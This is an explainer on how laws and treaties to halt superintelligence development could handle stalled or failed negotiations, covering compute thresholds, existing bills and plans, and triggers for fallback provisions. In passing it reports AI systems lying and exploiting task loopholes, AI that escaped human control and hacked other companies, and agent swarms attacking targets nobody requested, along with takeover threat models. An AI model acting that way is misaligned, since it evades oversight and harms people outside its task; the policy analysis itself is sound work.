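# Fallback provisions for a stalled or failed international halt to superintelligence

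## Phased halt plans and the points at which they can fail

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several AI companies are trying to, and some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop them, at least until someone can show how to do it safely. Most plans for such a halt are phased. A country first limits its own companies, then negotiates a treaty with other countries, and only later permits more powerful systems under agreed conditions. The treaty depends on foreign governments, which may refuse, delay, or agree and later change their minds.

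A fallback provision sets out in advance what happens to the limits if countries never conclude the treaty, or if it never takes effect or breaks down. It might keep the limits in force, tighten them, let them lapse on a fixed date, or tie them to what other countries do.

### Why some people want a halt

The fullest draft of a halt treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. Its case for a halt starts with how developers make AI. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably tell from those weights why a model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models sometimes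 lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers cannot prevent this now, they have little reason to expect to control a system that outthinks them, and that a failure at that level could be permanent. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI can outperform people at every task.

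In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The same month Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligence. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cites a call, joined by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

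Many people oppose a long halt. Some argue that AI systems could soon do most of the research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They also concede that a halt would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead, burdening industry and creating surveillance powers that a government could abuse. These drawbacks are worse for a country that halts alone, because it bears most of them while rivals keep developing the technology it considers dangerous.

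The definition of superintelligence affects how much a halt would cost. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of an American bill that has not become law, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's definition, "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", is much narrower. Read literally, the bill's wording might cover products already on sale.

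Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. They would have to stop training general-purpose models beyond a set size and researching more efficient ways to train them. Owners of large groups of AI chips could keep them, but only in monitored facilities.

### The three phases

A purely national ban leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, and each developer can justify carrying on by pointing to the others. The plans therefore aim for a treaty, but they also call for action before one is agreed, because negotiations take time and AI capabilities grow in the meantime.

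*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national measures intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It then adds international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, and ends with research towards powerful AI under human control. The MIRI draft agreement is a treaty text for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its illustrative path starts with exchanges of information, continues with a verified ban on large training runs, and ends with the eventual safe development of superintelligence.

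The order of the steps determines what would remain if the talks failed. Under *A Narrow Path*, national limits would already bind companies. The early stages of MIRI's illustrative path are mostly declarations, hotlines, disclosures and voluntary commitments, and the ban on large training runs comes only with the negotiated agreement. If negotiations broke down before then, a government would have better information about its rival's data centres but no halt in place, unless it had passed one separately. The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to *A Narrow Path* in its order. It would ban superintelligence at home, pause advanced development until a new regulator had rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

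Temporary limits can also give governments time to negotiate a treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power from research on making models more capable to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that doing this from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. One candidate is the plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If negotiating the durable regime took two years, the delay would end about a year before the regime was agreed.

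### How a compute threshold works

Most of these plans need a limit that an inspector can check before anyone knows what a new model can do. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the total is roughly

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training.

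The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and estimated compute to an international technical body and get its approval. The body can pause the run if it finds something alarming. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the training a model gets after its initial run on large amounts of text.

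The draft also requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If an H100 sustains about 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach 10^24. A laboratory below the cluster limit could therefore carry out a run that needed approval on unmonitored chips, but it would struggle to reach the threshold for banned training.

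The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high.

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The older standard estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements in post-training. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, developers could reproduce it within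 the 10^24 limit after a little over four years at the threefold rate, about 20 months at 16-fold, or a little over 13 months at 60-fold. These figures assume that research continues at its recent pace, which the draft's restrictions on research aim to prevent. A national law that capped training compute but didn't restrict research would lack that protection.

The starting point of 10^26 may be too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than that. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because groups of chips too small to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous work. Another commenter replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may well have used more.

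There are other ways to use a compute threshold, or to replace it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold triggers audits and close oversight, with power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its initial training. Loss tracks capability more directly than compute does because more efficient training methods lower the loss for the same compute. But it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code, and Kaplan regards it as an incomplete basis for a limit.

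### Four kinds of failure

**Talks never begin.** In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The laboratories did not stop, and no government imposed a moratorium. If a fallback provision's deadline had run from the opening of negotiations, it would never have started to run. The provision needs a trigger (the date, event or measurement that brings it into effect) that does not depend on another government joining talks, such as the end of a fixed period after the national law takes effect. Diplomats can still prepare before talks begin, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that governments could adopt quickly after an AI crisis.

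**Talks stall.** In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. The conference works by consensus, and three decades later there is no treaty, though nobody has had to announce that the effort failed. If talks on a halt drifted in the same way, a country that had already halted could end them by dropping its limits, but keeping the limits indefinitely would let a rival negotiate slowly and catch up. The provision therefore needs a test of progress as well as a date.

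**A treaty exists but does not take effect, or lacks a key country.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have signed without ratifying. Negotiators have already settled the text by this stage, so reopening it may achieve little. It is more useful to decide whether the willing countries should apply the treaty among themselves in the meantime, and how to bring in the missing one. For an AI treaty, there might be little time to do this. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, even an agreement between the United States and China would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

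**A working treaty collapses.** The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited duration. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. If an AI treaty collapsed this way, states that left might still have the chips and trained staff to resume development at once, so the others would need a response they could carry out in weeks or months. If the treaty had replaced earlier national limits, its collapse could also leave no limits in force, unless national law automatically revived the earlier ones.

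### Reciprocity, lead and breakout time

Reciprocity means that other countries accept limits equivalent to one's own. It can be partial, as when a rival accepts a cap on training but refuses inspections, so a fallback provision has to specify how much is enough.

A country's lead is the time a follower would need to match its present AI capability. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause without China might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Catching up would not mean building superintelligence, and they consider it unclear how long that would take from the current frontier. The lead therefore limits how long a country can halt alone before it loses its position, but it is a much weaker guide to how long everyone has before the danger arrives.

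Breakout time is how long a country would need to build a prohibited system after it stopped complying with a treaty. It depends heavily on what equipment the treaty lets countries keep. The MIRI draft lets chips stay in use under monitoring, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a determined country could then build a prohibited system quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give other countries far more time to react, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

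A drafter can borrow from the plans and bills that already exist, and then has eight decisions to make:

1. What counts as a stall, and who decides that one has occurred.
2. Whether to halt before any other country has agreed to.
3. Which national measures to keep without reciprocity, and on what conditions.
4. How long governments would realistically keep those measures.
5. When the measures expire, and who can renew them.
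6. How much notice a country must give before it leaves a treaty, and what it must do during that period.
7. What the remaining countries do about one that refuses to join or leaves.
8. How development resumes if a government gives up the halt.

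## What existing plans and bills say about failed negotiations

A government that adopts a phased plan needs to know what counts as failure in the treaty talks, what happens to its own limits if the talks fail, how long those limits last, who may leave, and what participants will do about countries outside. The outlines and published summaries of existing plans and bills contain no test for stalled talks, and the limits in some of them would continue unchanged whatever the outcome of the talks.

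### National limits that start without a treaty

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would leave more in place than most plans if talks failed, because countries would adopt its national measures, known as Phase 0, immediately. These measures would ban AI that improves other AI, as well as systems that can escape the environment in which their developers run them. Developers would have to keep their models bounded and predictable, get a licence for any model above a certain size, and make a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) before deploying one. National regulators with some independence from politicians could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

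Every country able to build superintelligence would have to adopt Phase 0 for these measures to prevent it for the 20 years ControlAI expects. That is already much of what a treaty would have to achieve. If the United States adopted Phase 0 and China did not, Chinese companies could continue, and the 20 years would shrink to however long they needed to build superintelligence. The plan's three-phase outline has no deadline for creating the international institutions of Phase 1, and no rule for a country whose rivals never adopt Phase 0.

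ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), has since put the steps in a clearer order in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing its development everywhere, and work with other countries on an agreement. Members could respond to an outsider's attempt to build it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti thinks this is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines for making them, and Nvidia in the United States supplies most of the leading designs. But he also warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could, within a few years, make the resources needed for superintelligence too small to monitor. That would be a problem for a 20-year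 Phase 0 if governments left its initial limits unchanged.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced AI, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would last only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements, and also to coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

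As the sponsors describe the bill, failed talks would not affect the pause or the ban. The pause would end when American officials finished writing their rules, even if China had agreed to nothing, and the ban would continue even if a Chinese company were close to building the prohibited system. A president could follow the stated policy of seeking agreements half-heartedly for years.

The "permanent" ban could also be repealed, since Congress can undo any statute by passing another. Cappelletti thought the ban was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, with President Trump resisting calls for more oversight. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes passage somewhat more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

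### Halts that arrive with the treaty

MIRI's plan sets binding limits only through the negotiated agreement, so companies could continue development if talks broke down early. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon. They offer it as an end goal, with a text ready for rapid use once world leaders are alarmed enough to want it. If talks never begin, the plan amounts to waiting.

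Delay weakens the draft, because its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years of fruitless talks a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the talks began. If it falls 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's recent range, that figure rises to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

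Negotiators would have to cut the ceiling to about 10^23 FLOP in the first case, and to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in the second, to keep AI capability at the level they first intended. The second figure is below the level at which the draft requires any approval. The draft lets governments change the thresholds during and after negotiations, but a country that had slowed the talks would have to accept a much stricter ceiling than the one it was already reluctant to sign.

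Members would have more options once the treaty was in force. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could grow later but would stay small so that it could amend the rules quickly. A dispute between those two countries would also affect the council. The halt would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, which could take decades. The fifteenth and last article covers withdrawal. According to MIRI, signatories would not have to enforce the prohibition on countries outside the treaty, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Those measures start with sanctions and extend, as a last resort, to military operations.

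MIRI does not think the treaty needs every country. It argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect development elsewhere, which would keep holdouts from overtaking the countries that stopped. This is plausible for a small holdout but less so for China, because Scher and colleagues' claim that a coalition could contain everyone else is about one led by both the United States and China. A coalition without China could still restrict China's supply of chips, but it would be trying to contain the second most advanced AI developer in the world.

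Plan A, the AI Futures Project's route to a later superintelligence in *AI 2040*, also leaves a long gap between the agreement and the halt. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. If relations broke down in 2032, for example, the pause would not yet have started.

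*Agreements Have a Clock* also proposes a test for any such plan. Mutual restraint addresses the fear of losing technological leadership only if each country can respond in time when the other secretly advances, and the time available to respond can change during the pause. Staying in an agreement might therefore become unsafe for a country before anyone has broken it, and a definition of failure that covers only violations would leave out this case.

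The idea of starting from a treaty dates back to at least 2023, when there were few concrete proposals of any kind. That year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drafted a worldwide moratorium using principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues also count Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* among the plans for preventing superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

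### Slowing down when China may not join

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow development, which is less than asking for a halt. If the effort failed, governments might have better tools, but the letter would not have put any limit on development.

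Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Few treaties are negotiated that fast, so on this timetable countries' actions without a treaty would matter more than the treaty itself.

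Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check their safety practices. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen strictly in order, and Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally.

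The first two steps could therefore still go ahead if China refused to take part. Amodei also regards the evaluators' access as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. A country that kept the evaluators in place after failed talks would already have some of the means of verification ready for a second attempt.

How long the slowdown itself could continue is less clear. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and wants to gain it without giving up the American lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, and halves its pace while the follower carries on as before. The follower gains half a month every month and draws level after a year. By then the leader has made six months of progress instead of twelve, so it has delayed its own development by six months. If it stops completely, the follower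 draws level after six months, and the delay is again six months. In general, with a lead of L and the leader moving at a fraction f of its old pace,

time until the follower draws level = L / (1 − f)

delay gained by then = (1 − f) × L / (1 − f) = L.

A leader acting alone can spread the delay over a longer period, but the total delay can't exceed its lead without losing that lead. The calculation probably understates the possible delay a little, since followers learn from the leader's models and would advance more slowly without them. Even so, a year or two is much longer than six months, and the difference has to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down.

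*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, as its third step, seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a fallback of a sort, though it depends on the judgement of one company with a great deal to lose by stopping.

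The second essay also outlines legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. Waits this short can be kept without a treaty, but each uses up part of the lead, and a developer that releases several such models a year would use it up quickly.

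Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead asserted more than demonstrated. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. A drafter would have to answer the same questions before writing a rule that releases a country from its limits once it loses its lead.

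### Bills that let officials stop a model

Three other American bills would regulate advanced AI without banning superintelligence. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. They matter here because if talks failed, a government might have to rely on the powers it already had.

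Among existing plans and bills, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, offers the most to fall back on if negotiations fail. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to maintain human oversight and to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Officials could also tighten or loosen the limits depending on how negotiations went, without a new law each time. A government that disliked limits could use the same discretion to set them very loosely.

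Timing is a weakness of the draft. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Until then the government would depend on the emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A stalled negotiation would not by itself show that any model met that description, so the power would be hard to use to keep a general halt going while diplomats tried again.

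Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Limits on release do much less for a halt than limits on training, because a company could keep building more powerful systems and using them in its own research. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent organisations to test models, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators.

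All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which was meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If a state had passed its own limits on training, a president who gave up on the talks could not remove them just by relaxing the federal rules. Congress would have to override the state law, or a court would have to strike it down. This would help limits survive a diplomatic failure, but it would also complicate any promise to China of a precise American response.

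### The answers side by side

A dash in the table means that the plan's outline, or the published account of the bill, does not contain an answer to that question. Summaries omit clauses, so a bill's full text may still contain one.

| Text | What counts as failure | National limits without a treaty | How long they last | Who may leave | Response to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Collapse through rivalry or rogue development; no date | Phase 0 applies at once | Meant to hold for 20 years | — | International institutions in Phase 1 |
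| Draft treaty from Scher and colleagues | Work towards superintelligence, by members or others | Mostly voluntary steps in the early stages | Treaty halt lasts until development is safe, possibly decades | Members, under Article XV | Incentives, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Plan A in *AI 2040* | One side secretly advancing | — | Pause from 2035 to 2040 | Either country, as the agreement is voluntary | — |
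| Essays by Amodei | — | Evaluators, and coordination among democracies | An extra year or two, if possible | Companies, while the commitments are voluntary | Export controls continue alongside talks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | — | Ban and pause both apply | Ban permanent; pause until federal rules exist | Congress can repeal it | Agreements, allied coordination and export controls |
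| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model; no test for talks | Emergency orders, later bounds on pace | Most measures start after 18 months; end date — | Congress can repeal it | — |
| MONITOR Act | A model that does not win approval; no test for talks | Approval before release | — | Congress can repeal it | — |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model; no test for talks | Evaluations and power to block models | — | Congress can repeal it | — |

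### Talks and limits on separate timetables

The entries under "What counts as failure" concern dangerous models, cheating or the collapse of limits already in place. None is a test for stalled talks, and talks can stall for years without any of these conditions being met. The limits then end, or continue, for reasons unrelated to the negotiations.

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end when a new department finished its rules, regardless of how international talks were going. Suppose Congress enacted it in 2027 and the department finished in 2029. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force, so talks on AI could easily still be under way. American companies would then resume advanced development, under licence, while American negotiators were asking China to stop. If the department took ten years instead,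 the pause would last ten years even if China left the talks in the first year.

*A Narrow Path* sets a long period at the outset, which avoids the first of these problems but not the second. The period would be 20 years whether a country's rivals had all joined or all refused. That might be the right choice, since someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone has little reason to build it merely because another country is trying to. But the choice has large consequences, and a legislature ought to make it openly.

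### Defection before and after signature

A red-team critique, which deliberately looks for ways a plan could fail, tested *A Narrow Path* against China's political system. Its main complaint about timing is that the plan addresses defection by states in Phase 1, once a treaty system exists, although the incentives to defect are present from the start. China now struggles to produce the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has reason to comply with an agreement that preserves its access to foreign markets. That reason weakens as its own chip industry improves. The critic applies the same logic to the United States, which already has less to fear from being cut off.

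If this is right, threats to withhold chips work best in the early years of a treaty. Governments would do better to agree on the consequences of defection before they sign, while each still needs something from the other. In the critic's scenario for a late collapse, one country openly supports a laboratory that skirts the rules, the other does the same, and the two start racing again.

The critique also describes failures that nobody would announce. Chinese regulators, under pressure from officials and companies, might accept a little under-reporting on one training run and a weakened test on another. Local governments might protect a laboratory that brought them growth and prestige. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Companies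 could also train several models, each below the compute threshold, and then merge them into a much more capable one.

A fallback provision triggered by a formal withdrawal would miss all of this, because the treaty would still be in force and every government would say it was complying. To catch such cases, the trigger would have to include findings by inspectors independent of the national regulator. The critic doubts that a regulator in China could be truly independent, and suggests aiming instead for competence, transparency and outside supervision. China's civil nuclear industry already works roughly this way, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency working alongside Chinese bodies.

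These are arguments from analogy. Smog and nuclear power differ from AI in how easily an inspector can observe them, and a company anywhere could try to merge smaller models. The critic also acknowledges that the American government and the leading laboratories may now be the larger obstacle to an agreement. Still, the point about timing does not depend on China's political system, because any country's reasons for complying can change after it signs.

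### Pressure on countries outside

Most of the texts that deal with countries outside the agreement rely on export controls or sanctions. The critique of *A Narrow Path* proposes adding inducements, such as access to markets, a share in the benefits of safe AI, and advanced chips with built-in safeguards. Offering chips conflicts with Amodei's position, because the United States can't trade chips for China's agreement if it keeps its chip export controls whatever China does. A drafter has to decide which controls are permanent security policy and which a negotiator may trade.

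Chip controls create another problem when talks fail. A country that has halted its own development can present them as part of a common effort to prevent superintelligence, but if it then lifts its halt and keeps the controls, they help it win the race. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and the question is especially pressing at that point. China would have good reason to conclude that the halt had been a way of holding it back, and a second round of talks would be harder to start.

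## Deciding when negotiations have stalled

Governments seldom admit that treaty talks have failed. Diplomats want to keep a channel open, a rival may gain from delay, and both sides can point to the next meeting as a reason to wait. A fallback provision therefore needs a trigger that somebody can apply even while negotiators still call the talks productive.

The candidates are a calendar deadline, a diplomatic event such as a walkout, a measurement of what AI systems can do, and a change in the gap between countries. Any of them can produce a false alarm, in which the provision takes effect although the talks would have succeeded, or a missed alarm, in which it stays dormant although they have failed. If a false alarm would cost F and a missed alarm M, acting is worthwhile once

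probability that the talks have failed > F / (F + M).

The harm from each mistake depends on what the provision does. If it lifts the limits, a false alarm ends a halt that the rival might have been about to match. Someone who considers that four times as bad as waiting too long should want to be 80% sure that negotiations have failed before triggering the provision. If the provision only forces a debate in the legislature, a false alarm does little harm, and a 20% chance that negotiations have failed may be enough to trigger it.

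### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In 2013, the parties agreed to take up the subject. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

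The group's instructions grew more ambitious in small steps. In 2021 states asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN 2022). In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN 2025). But the convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. Delegates skipped the general debate and adopted a report that set the dates of more sessions.

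Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that by October 2026, 163 countries had voted in a General Assembly committee to move to negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, while Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

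On 21 November the conference agreed to two years of drafting. States will decide only after they have written the text whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese talks on AI are much newer. Reuters first reported plans for them in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). In September, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or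 what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. If a law's limits depended on "an agreement on superintelligence", an agreement to set up a hotline for incidents involving ordinary chatbots might meet that condition.

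Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the governments published no text of either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but neither government has publicly put a halt on the agenda.

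### A calendar deadline

A deadline lets the legislature decide in advance when to treat negotiations as stalled, so nobody has to interpret the diplomacy later. Such a rule is hard to dispute but easy to game. A rival that wants the halt to end can delay the talks until the deadline passes, while one that wants it to continue can offer a draft agreement with little substance a week before. The halting government can also keep asking for extensions.

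If the weapons talks had carried a three-year deadline from the decision to begin them, it would have expired in late 2016, around the time states replaced their informal meetings with a formal group. Declaring the talks stalled then would have been correct, since there is still no treaty ten years later, but most diplomats would have disagreed at the time.

The provision also has to specify what the talks must produce by the deadline. The expert group's last mandate ran for three years, and the group finished on time. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The talks would have satisfied a provision that required "a report by the end of 2026" but not one that required a binding text.

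Campaigners have already tried setting a deadline for AI rules. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions is perhaps the closest, but it has no published text and no means of enforcement. The signatories had no power to attach consequences to their deadline, so when it passes, no law will change and no government will have to answer for missing it.

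Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance, and that durable rules may emerge only in response to a crisis. If so, a long stall could end suddenly. A halt that expired automatically at a deadline might end a few months before a disaster made the treaty possible, which is a reason to require a decision at the deadline instead.

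### A diplomatic event

Walkouts are easy to observe but poor evidence of failure. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, came back in 1985, and had a treaty by the end of 1987. If the walkout had triggered a fallback provision, states would have given up on one of the more successful arms agreements of the Cold War. In the weapons talks, states kept attending and renewing the mandate for 13 years, so a walkout clause would not have been triggered even though the talks had stalled.

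A vaguer phrase such as "collapse of the talks" would cover more cases, but people would disagree about when it applied. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", as did his foreign ministry, JURIST reported, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. The Guardian described the talks as having collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A government could therefore have cited a respectable source to argue either that the talks had collapsed or that they had not.

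The American–Chinese record is also hard to interpret. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and China's State Council as saying "in November 2026". An October meeting would have satisfied the American commitment but not the Chinese one. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but it is unclear whether that was the promised exchange or whether officials held a separate one. A clause triggered by a missed meeting could therefore already be in dispute, two months after the announcement.

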